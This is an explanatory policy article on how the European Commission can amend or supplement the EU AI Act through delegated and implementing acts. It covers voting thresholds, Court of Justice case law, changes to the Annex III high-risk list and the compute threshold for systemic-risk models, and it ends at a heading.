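# Delegated and implementing acts as tools for updating the EU AI Act

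## How can the European Commission change the details of an EU law?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, passed it in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems on the market only if their providers meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex I refers to EU product-safety laws, and Annex III, the high-risk list, names uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act sets transparency duties for chatbots and some other systems, and few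 or no duties for most AI systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and sets extra duties for the most capable ones, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

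Much of the AI Act depends on lists, numbers and procedures that will go out of date faster than the rest of the law. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change or fill in some of them without a new act of Parliament and Council. In *Delegated and Implementing Acts*, the Oxford lawyer Paul Craig gives the usual reasons for this: legislators cannot foresee everything, they may lack the time or expertise to settle every point, and some follow-up rules have to come quickly. In its *Initiative to complement the common understanding on delegated acts* (2015), the Council also valued delegation because it keeps the legislature from being overburdened. Craig warns against assuming that legislators decide the principles and delegate only trivia, since the details can be as controversial as the law they fill in.

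That worry shaped the system. From the early days of the European Economic Community, the Council let the Commission write secondary rules but required it to consult committees of national officials first, a procedure that became known as comitology. Parliament disliked it because the committees represented governments and gave Parliament little say, and the Commission's leadership disliked the constraint. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 divided these rules into delegated acts, which can alter a law, and implementing acts, which cannot. Parliament and the Council gained a veto over delegated acts, while the committees remained for implementing acts.

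### Delegated acts

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) (consolidated text, European Union, 2016), a law passed by Parliament and Council, called the basic act, may empower the Commission to adopt acts of general application that "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that act. The basic act must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Amending means rewriting the law's own text, for instance an entry in an annex. Supplementing means adding a rule in a separate act without changing the law's text. The EU's Court of Justice enforced this distinction in case C-286/14, decided in 2016, when it annulled a Commission regulation that had inserted a new part into an annex although the basic act had given only a power to supplement.

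The AI Act delegates powers to the European Commission in ten articles, and Article 97 sets the procedure for all of them (European Commission, *Article 97*, version in force since 27 July 2026). The Commission first drafts the act and consults experts designated by each member state. According to Recital 173 of the Act, Parliament and Council receive all the documents at the same time as those experts, and their own experts have access to the meetings (reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 97 AI Act* page). The advice does not bind the Commission (Del Monte and Mańko, 2021, *Understanding delegated and implementing acts*). The Commission then adopts the act on its own authority and notifies Parliament and Council simultaneously.

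After the Commission notifies them of a delegated act, Parliament and Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner. An act notified on 1 March would normally clear the procedure on 1 June, or on 1 September after an extension. The Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* page gives a general initial period of two months, so the AI Act allows more time than usual. A simple majority in the Council is enough for an extension, according to a note on a product-safety act, the Council of the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 27.8.2024 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2024). An objection from either institution stops the act, but neither can amend it.

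The Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts last five years. Most run from 1 August 2024, but the two added by the 2026 amendment run from 27 July 2026. The Commission must report on how it has used the powers nine months before the period ends, so by about the end of October 2028 for the older ones. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before they expire. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, but delegated acts already in force stay in force.

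Under Article 290, Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against the objection. For the Council, the article specifies only "a qualified majority", of which there are two kinds. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page, the ordinary kind requires 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The reinforced kind requires 72% of member states (20 of 27) and has the same population threshold.

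The Council needs a reinforced majority to object to a delegated act. Article 238(2) TFEU, in the same consolidated treaty of the European Union (2016), requires this majority whenever the Council does not act on a proposal from the Commission, and the Council objects on its own initiative to an act the Commission has already adopted. The Commission reads the rule the same way. Its questions and answers on a delegated act on gas and nuclear energy that it presented in 2022, reprinted in EUbusiness' *EU Taxonomy Complementary Climate Delegated Act covering certain nuclear and gas activities* (2022), put the Council's threshold at 20 states with 65% of the population. That act belonged to a different law, but the voting rule comes from the treaty, so it also applies to the AI Act.

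This threshold is hard to reach. Any eight states can block an objection to a delegated act by declining to support it, and so can a few large ones. Germany, France and Italy together hold about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 states cannot reach the required 65% on their own.

### Implementing acts

Member states normally carry out EU law themselves. Under Article 291 TFEU, a law that needs uniform conditions across the Union gives the Commission the power to set them through implementing acts. These acts are binding, but they may not change any part of that law. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) sets out how member states control the Commission's use of this power. Article 98 of the AI Act sets up a committee under that regulation and prescribes the regulation's stricter procedure, the examination procedure.

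The committee consists of one delegation per member state and is chaired by a Commission official, who does not vote. The chair normally submits the draft at least 14 days before the meeting. Members can propose changes, and the chair must look for the solution with the widest support. The committee then votes. An opinion for or against the draft requires a qualified majority, which is at least 15 states with at least 65% of the population. If neither side reaches that majority, the committee delivers no opinion.

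- After a positive opinion the Commission must adopt the act.
- After a negative opinion it may not. It can bring an amended draft back to the committee within two months, or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month.
- If neither side musters a qualified majority, the committee has delivered no opinion, and the Commission may adopt the act or revise it. It may not adopt it at this stage if a simple majority of member states (14) opposes the draft, if the basic act rules out adoption without an opinion, or if the act concerns certain sensitive subjects.

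The arithmetic is less obvious than it sounds because it involves population figures. The table below applies the 2026 figures from the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) to a vote on an imaginary draft under the AI Act. In this example, every state that does not vote against the draft votes in favour.

| States voting against | Share of EU population | Outcome | Commission's options |
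|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Poland, Hungary (4 states) | 38.8% | No opinion: the 23 supporters hold only 61.2% | Adopt, or revise |
| The same four with Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovakia and Slovenia (14 states) | 46.0% | No opinion, but a simple majority opposes | Revise, or go to the appeal committee |
| The same 14 with Germany and the Netherlands (16 states) | 68.5% | Negative opinion | Revise, or go to the appeal committee |

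The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives, usually more senior ones, and the Commission again chairs it. It votes by the same qualified majority and must give its opinion within two months of the referral. At this stage, however, a simple majority against the draft is no longer enough to block it. If the 14 states in the second row of the table opposed the draft again and no state changed its vote, the appeal committee would deliver no opinion and the Commission could adopt the act even though most governments opposed it. The 16 states in the last row could block it permanently if they all voted against it again.

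On sensitive subjects such as taxation, financial services and "the protection of the health or safety of humans, animals or plants", the Commission cannot adopt a draft act if the first committee delivers no opinion, even if hardly anyone voted against it. The Commission must then revise the draft or appeal. This rule has produced much of the appeal committee's work. The *Report from the Commission on the working of committees during 2013* counted 23 drafts sent there, 21 of them on health and consumer protection. If the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, the decision is left to the Commission. This happened in 2016 with the weedkiller glyphosate. According to the Commission, the member states found no majority for or against, so it had to decide without their support.

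The health or safety rule could apply to some implementing acts under the AI Act, depending on their subject. The AI Act's stated aims include protecting health and safety, so a government could argue that the rule covers measures on dangerous systems, for example. That argument looks weaker for an implementing act on page limits and deadlines.

Parliament has little say over implementing acts. Parliament or the Council can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers in the basic act. The Commission must then review the draft and reply, but it does not have to amend or withdraw the draft.

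### One implementing act from draft to force

The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models (Article 92) and fine their providers (Article 101), but leaves the procedures to an implementing act. In early December 2025, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was drafting a single text for both and that national officials would discuss the procedures on 15 December. The Commission published a draft and took public comments from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* by the law firm CMS (2026). The Commission generally gives committee members an overview of public comments, according to its *Implementing acts* page.

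The European Commission adopted the resulting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and published it the next day. The committee's opinion was favourable, since the sixth recital states that the measures are in accordance with the opinion of the "Artificial Intelligence Committee". The regulation entered into force on 10 August, the twentieth day after publication, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page confirms this date. This was just under eight months after the planned December discussion and five months after the public draft. A delegated act would have had a three-month wait for objections after adoption.

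The text is procedural, but it will affect providers. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code and can require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days, up from 14 in the March draft, to answer the preliminary findings in no more than 50 pages. The recitals do not explain the extra week, so it is hard to tell whether companies or governments secured it. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

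There are few other implementing acts under the AI Act. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 of 7 March 2025 set out rules for a scientific panel of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models. The Commission has also worked on an act for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision, and another for the AI Office's proceedings on AI systems rather than models.

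### Where the Court draws the lines

The Commission cannot change the essential elements of the basic act. The leading case on which elements are essential, C-355/10, concerned patrols at sea. In 2010 the Council used a power to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, the law on guarding the EU's outer borders, to adopt rules that let border guards stop and board ships and take the people on them to a third country. Parliament sued, and in 2012 the Court annulled the rules. It held that only the legislature may adopt provisions that require political choices, in the sense of weighing conflicting interests, or that confer powers to interfere seriously with people's fundamental rights. The Court added that the legislature's own view of what is essential is not decisive, because the test must rest on objective factors that judges can review. The case arose under the pre-Lisbon committee rules,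 but Article 290 contains the same limit. Craig describes the Court's earlier reading of "essential elements" as loose, and the reading in C-355/10 is plainly stricter. The case is clearly relevant to the AI Act, which regulates, among other things, how police may use facial recognition.

The judges have been less strict about the choice between the two instruments. In C-427/12, a 2014 case about fees for approving biocides, the Commission argued that Parliament and Council should have given it a delegated power instead of an implementing one. The Court replied that the legislature has discretion over this choice and that judges will intervene only for a manifest error. Craig finds this unsatisfactory. He accepts that the legislature may use either instrument, but argues that whether a given rule "supplements" a law is a legal question, and that believing the rule does not supplement the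 law "does not make it so". He also notes a problem with the timing, since legislators choose the instrument before anyone has written the act.

The Court clarified the test slightly in C-88/14, decided in 2015. Under EU visa rules, the Commission could suspend a country's visa exemption for twelve months through a delegated act that added a footnote to an annex. The Commission argued that the footnote merely disguised an implementing act as a delegated one. The Court disagreed because the suspension changed what the law required, at least temporarily. It also held that the choice of instrument does not depend on how much discretion the Commission has. The three institutions have since agreed on non-binding criteria for choosing between the two kinds of act, according to *Delegated act or implementing act* (2020), a briefing from the European Institute of Public Administration.

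Regulation 2026/1755 shows why it remains hard to distinguish implementing a law from supplementing it. Its recitals include the need "to introduce limitation periods", and it gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is a detail of how to apply Article 101 or a new rule that supplements the Act. After C-427/12, the legislature's choice of an implementing act would probably survive a challenge. A provider could still argue that a particular clause goes beyond the power in the AI Act, since the Court reviews whether implementing acts conform to the basic act.

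### What is neither

The Commission also issues guidelines explaining how it interprets the AI Act, for instance what counts as a prohibited practice. These guidelines do not bind courts and cannot change the obligations in the Act. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models cannot change those obligations either. It is voluntary, and providers can either sign it to help show that they comply or show this in other ways.

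The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk without a delegated act, because the decision, though binding, only applies existing criteria to a single provider. To change the criteria, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act and give Parliament and the Council time to object.

The Artificial Intelligence Committee is also easy to confuse with the AI Board, since member states send representatives to both. The Board advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate, but it does not vote on implementing acts. In Regulation 2026/1755, the opinion mentioned in the recitals comes from the Committee. The Board appears only in a later article, in a list of bodies whose internal documents a provider under investigation may not see.

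## Which parts of the AI Act can the Commission change, and how could it extend the high-risk list?

Ten articles of the AI Act delegate fourteen separate powers to the Commission. Most concern annexes that set out what a provider's documentation must contain, how a high-risk system is assessed, or which uses count as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI added the powers in Articles 2(13) and 30(2).

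| Article | What a delegated act can do | May or shall? |
|---|---|---|
| 2(13) | Limit AI Act duties where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection | Shall, by 2 August 2027 |
| 6(6) | Add or reword the conditions that exempt some systems on the high-risk list | May, on concrete and reliable evidence |
| 6(7) | Delete such conditions | Shall, if concrete and reliable evidence shows that protection requires it; no date |
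| 7(1) | Add uses to the high-risk list (Annex III) or modify them | May |
| 7(3) | Remove uses from the list | May |
| 11(3) | Amend Annex IV, on the technical documentation for high-risk systems | May |
| 30(2) | Amend Annex XIV, the codes that define which AI systems an assessment body may check | May |
| 43(5) | Update Annexes VI and VII, on the procedures for checking high-risk systems | May |
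| 43(6) | Require an outside body to check systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III | May |
| 47(5) | Update Annex V, on the provider's declaration of conformity | May |
| 51(3) | Change the thresholds for systemic-risk models; supplement benchmarks and indicators | Shall, when necessary to reflect the state of the art; no date |
| 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating systemic-risk models | May |
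| 53(5) | Set methods for measuring items in model documentation, such as compute and energy use | May |
| 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII, on the documentation for general-purpose models | May |

In the table, "may" stands for the Act's phrase "is empowered to", which leaves the decision to the Commission. "Shall" creates a duty, but under Articles 6(7) and 51(3) that duty depends on how the Commission interprets the evidence or the state of the art, so a breach would be hard to prove. A duty with a fixed deadline is easier to enforce. In 2015, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had acted unlawfully by missing a deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals (case T-521/14).

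There was no sign by December 2026 that the Commission had used any of the fourteen powers. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks only the Omnibus's changes. This evidence is indirect, because the consolidated text would not show an act that supplements the law without amending it.

Some of these powers matter much more than others. Most providers in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III check their own compliance, and under Article 43(6) the Commission could make them pay an outside body to do it. The power in Article 30(2) is more administrative. It concerns Annex XIV, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sorts AI systems into types, such as emotion recognition or image processing, so that authorities can record what each assessment body is competent to check.

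### What only Parliament and the Council can change

The Commission cannot change the prohibitions in Article 5, so Parliament and the Council had to use the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists it as the ninth prohibited practice.

The Commission also cannot change the eight area headings of Annex III: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It can add a use under a heading, but it cannot widen the heading or add a ninth. Article 112 requires it to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the headings need to change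 (European Commission, *Article 112*). Changing them would require new legislation.

The same goes for the transparency duties in Article 50, the list of product-safety laws in Annex I and the Act's start dates. In 2026 the legislators themselves moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply. They also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

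### Adding, modifying and removing uses

Article 7(1) sets two conditions for adding a use to Annex III or modifying one, and both must hold. Under the area condition, the AI systems must be intended for use in one of the eight areas. Under the risk condition, they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the systems already listed. To assess the risk, the Commission must take into account eleven criteria, which fall into four groups:

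- **The system:** its intended purpose, how widely people use it or are likely to, what data it processes (especially sensitive data), and how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it.
- **The harm:** harm it has already caused or documented concerns about it, and how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it would fall mainly on one group.
- **The people affected:** whether they depend on the outcome and can realistically opt out, whether they are vulnerable or in a weaker position than the user of the system, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.
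- **Benefits and existing law:** how large and likely the benefits are, and whether other EU law already offers redress (claims for damages do not count) or prevents most of the risk.

The Act does not weight these criteria. In its first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" as long as it duly considers them. It also says that novelty or public concern is not enough and that the risk must be "demonstrable and comparable". The wording of Article 7 is slightly less strict. It counts "significant concerns" about likely harm if reports or documented allegations support them, so the Commission does not have to wait until a system has hurt people.

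It is less clear which listed use a new one has to match in risk, because Article 7 refers only to the systems already in Annex III. Those include both facial recognition in public places and software that sorts job applications. Many new uses would qualify if matching the least risky entry were enough, and far fewer would if the standard were somewhere in the middle.

Removing a use from the list is harder, because under Article 7(3) the system must no longer pose "any significant risks" and deleting it must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. This test involves no comparison with other entries, so a use could become the safest on the list and still have to stay. The Commission's report paraphrases the test as no longer posing "a high risk of harm", which is looser than the article, but a court would apply the article. An amendment that narrows an entry counts as "modifying",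 but it also takes some systems off the list, so there is a good argument that those systems should have to pass the removal test.

It is also not entirely clear when the Commission can start using the power. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page says the article starts to apply to Annex III on 2 December 2027, although Article 97 conferred the power from 1 August 2024. The Commission's report says that monitoring and revision of the rules apply even before the high-risk rules do, which suggests that the Commission can act earlier. That reading makes practical sense because, for a new use to be on the list when the high-risk rules start, the Commission would have to notify the act by about 2 September 2027, or by 2 June to allow for an extended objection period.

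### Changing the exemptions

The Commission can also change the reach of the list without editing it, by changing the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3). Under that article, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The system must either perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt, and if they decide it is, they must document their reasoning and register the system.

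Article 6(6) lets the Commission add conditions or reword them if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if evidence of the same standard shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Article 6(8) bars any such change that would lower the Act's overall protection and requires changes to be consistent with any additions to the list under Article 7(1).

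An exemption applies across all eight areas, so adding one could release more systems from high-risk status than removing a single use from the list would. However, the Commission cannot change the rule that systems that profile people are always high-risk, because that rule is in a different subparagraph of Article 6(3) from the one it may amend, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

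The evidence could be poor, because much of it will probably come from providers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies measure risk in whatever way suits them. For example, a company that estimates risk only from recorded harms has a reason to record as few as possible.

### What the yearly review has produced

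Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the prohibitions need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission delivered its first report on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and proposed no change to Annex III. The next assessment is also due in 2026.

For part of its evidence, the Commission consulted member states through subgroups of the AI Board in May and June 2025, and many saw no need for changes. It also ran a public consultation that summer, which drew 547 responses. Around 20% of respondents suggested adding uses, widening existing ones or adding area headings. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, so support for it is hard to judge.

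The third source was the OECD's database of AI incidents, drawn mostly from media reports. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or roughly a tenth of the total, probably fell within an Annex III area. Many of these involved uses already on the list, but a "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use. Political disinformation was the main example.

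The Commission listed that topic for further monitoring, together with debt collection, critical infrastructure, essential services and AI companions. It treated only the gap concerning sexual deepfakes and child abuse material as more pressing. That gap was in Article 5, which the Commission has no delegated power to amend.

Caution was defensible, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply and the Commission had not issued its guidelines on classification. But Article 7 is about the risk that AI systems pose, which people can study before any provider has had to comply with the Act. The evidence was also old, as the newest incident in the analysis had happened almost a year before the report came out.

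### Example: more kinds of insurance

Point 5(c) of Annex III covers AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Several respondents to the consultation wanted to add other types of insurance, including car, home, professional liability and disability. The Commission could do this with a short delegated act that adds words to point 5(c).

The area condition requires the insurance to count as an essential private service. There is a good case that car insurance qualifies, because EU law makes third-party cover compulsory and many people need a car to get to work. There is also a good case for disability insurance, because it replaces lost income. Cover for cancelled holidays would probably not qualify.

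Disability insurance again looks like a strong candidate under the risk condition. Insurers use health data to price it, as they do for life insurance, and a refusal can leave someone without an income after an accident. Some insurers might already treat it as a form of health insurance, in which case an amendment would only confirm that reading. Car insurance is a less clear case. Drivers cannot opt out of it, and a pricing model could disadvantage people from poorer districts. But the data are usually less sensitive, customers can switch insurer, and an insurer can refund an excessive premium. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is equivalent.

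The Commission has not decided whether to amend point 5 of Annex III, the high-risk list. It promised to clarify many of the questions about point 5 in its guidelines, gather data on actual harms and look for gaps that might justify an amendment. The guidelines can explain what "health insurance" means, but they cannot add car insurance to the list.

### Example: AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends or partners, and some related products offer emotional support or self-help therapy. For these products, the risk condition may be the easier one to meet, because users can be young or lonely, they can become dependent on the product, and the conversations are often intimate. One member state and some consultation respondents raised the issue.

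The area condition is the obstacle, since none of the eight headings mentions companionship, consumer products or mental health. There are two possible ways in, and both are narrow:

- **Biometrics:** Emotion recognition is already high-risk under point 1(c), but the Act's definition covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A companion that analyses a user's voice or face could qualify, while one that infers sadness from the wording of a typed message normally would not.
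- **Essential services:** A therapy chatbot might count as part of the "enjoyment" of an essential private service, since some people use one in place of a therapist. This is much harder to argue for a virtual girlfriend.

The Commission's report says that most self-help chatbots do not match any of the listed uses, but it does not say whether they could fall within one of the listed areas. For debt collection, by contrast, it names two areas that might fit. If the Commission stretched the essential-services area to cover AI companions in general, a provider could ask the Court to annul the delegated act for exceeding the power in Article 7. The provider would have a good chance of winning, because only the legislators can change the areas.

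Adding a new area heading to Annex III, or passing a separate law, would be safer. Even a new heading might not cover a general assistant that people happen to use as a companion, because Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, which depends on what the provider says in its instructions and marketing.

Other rules cover companions in the meantime. Chatbots that meet the definition of a medical device fall under medical device law, the most manipulative ones may be illegal under Article 5, and users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The Commission wants to see how well these rules work first. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed companions as a possible subject for its advice on 16 November 2026.

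### How does one measure an "equivalent or greater" risk?

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. Article 112(11) requires the AI Office to develop "an objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. The May 2026 report presents a methodology, but mainly describes how officials gathered evidence and repeats the criteria in Article 7. It contains no scale or weights, so it doesn't provide a specific method for calculating risk either.

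The gap matters because different methods give different answers. The obvious one is expected risk, where one multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. The estimate depends heavily on whether P(E) refers to one conversation or to all of them. If one companion conversation in a million leads to serious harm, the risk per conversation is negligible, but ten million conversations a day would lead to about ten cases a day. Severity is also hard to measure, because lost privacy and discrimination have no natural unit. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) also describes the methods for assessing risks to fundamental rights as relatively immature.

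Gasiola and colleagues' own paper offers the best reply. Article 7 calls for a comparison, and people can rank harms without putting a number on them. Courts do something similar when they weigh one right against another. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which first assesses how badly a use could interfere with people's rights and considers probability only for uses that are serious enough. This also avoids a weakness of expected risk, which can make a catastrophic but rare harm look minor.

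The Commission already makes roughly this kind of comparison. It declined to list cameras that detect traffic offences because such offences are usually administrative, with milder consequences than the criminal cases that the law-enforcement entries cover. That comparison is sensible because the uses are similar, and comparing disability insurance with life insurance would work just as well. Ranking an AI companion against software that grades exams is much harder because the harms have little in common. In such cases, the Commission would have wide discretion, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had decided wrongly.

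### Using delegated acts to reduce duties

The Commission can also use delegated acts to ease the Act's requirements. The only power with a deadline, in Article 2(13), allows this for AI in products that fall under the eleven product-safety laws in Section A of Annex I, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers complained of having to satisfy two sets of rules for the same product. According to recital 5 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the aim is to reduce burdens and duplication while preserving the level of protection.

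By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI systems the limits cover, which duties they apply to, how far and on what conditions. It can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management. It can limit a duty only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and only if the limitation does not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides.

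The Commission must again judge equivalence without a scale for measuring it. This should be fairly easy for some duties. For example, medical device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks, so the Commission could plausibly limit the similar duty in Article 9. Equivalence looks harder to judge for the duty to examine training data for bias, because product-safety law mostly covers injuries and covers discrimination less.

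Manufacturers could have as little as six months between learning which duties still apply and having to comply with them. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, the objection period will run until 2 November 2027, or 2 February 2028 if Parliament or the Council extends it. The high-risk rules for these products start on 2 August 2028.

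## Should the Commission change the compute threshold for general-purpose AI models?

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act identifies most of these models by their training compute. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can change it by delegated act. Governments and experts have pressed for a change since 2025, but they disagree on what it should be.

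### How to estimate training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of such steps that go into training a model. For many large language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. The 6 is there because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

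6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. It is almost four times the current threshold, but only 38% of 10^26, the higher threshold most often discussed. The table compares the model with four others on Epoch's list.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Line at 10^25 | Line at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
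| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Above | Above |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Many developers keep their compute figures secret, so Epoch often has to estimate them from a model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission therefore depends on what providers report.

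The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what providers should count toward a model's compute total. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the provider discards. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. When a provider uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller one, which is called distillation, the smaller model's total also excludes the compute that went into the parent. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than its total suggests. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, which makes no difference for Llama 3.1-405B but could for a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

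### What happens above and below the line

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the notification can come months before release.

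Article 52 lets the provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and its duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that safeguards reduce systemic risk but do not remove a model from the systemic-risk class. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

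The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, the types of input and output, test results, and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel has 60 members, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

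| | Model above the line | Model designated below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the panel |
| Who must make the case | The provider, if it wants an exception | The Commission, using Annex XIII |
| When the duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Way out | Arguments sent with the notification | Request for reassessment, after six months at the earliest |

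By changing the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52(4), the Commission could make designation easier or harder without touching the 10^25 line.

### When does the Commission have to change the number?

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators in light of technological developments, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no date and does not define "state of the art". The Commission's guidelines describe the Commission as "empowered" to make these changes, which understates its duty to make them.

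The article gives two examples of technological developments, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which can justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need only about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, and the threshold would have to fall to that level to keep covering equally capable models.

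Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper and faster. At the chip speeds and 50% utilisation used in the guidelines' examples, 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips would take about 77 days to perform 10^25 operations, while the same number of H100 chips would take about 23 days. As hardware improves, more companies can cross a fixed threshold, and the leading ones can far exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6 times a year, partly because companies were also spending more. If the threshold had risen at that rate from 2023, it would have reached nearly 10^27 operations by 2026.

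Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models it is meant to capture. The Act compares a model with "the most advanced models", and the guidelines confirm that this is not a fixed level of capability. A model that only matches GPT-4 is no longer among them, however little compute it used, so better algorithms alone are a weak reason to lower the threshold. Growth in the largest training runs is also a weak reason to raise it if other frontier models use much less compute. It would be more useful for the Commission to know how much compute today's most advanced models need.

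### The Commission's own compute figures

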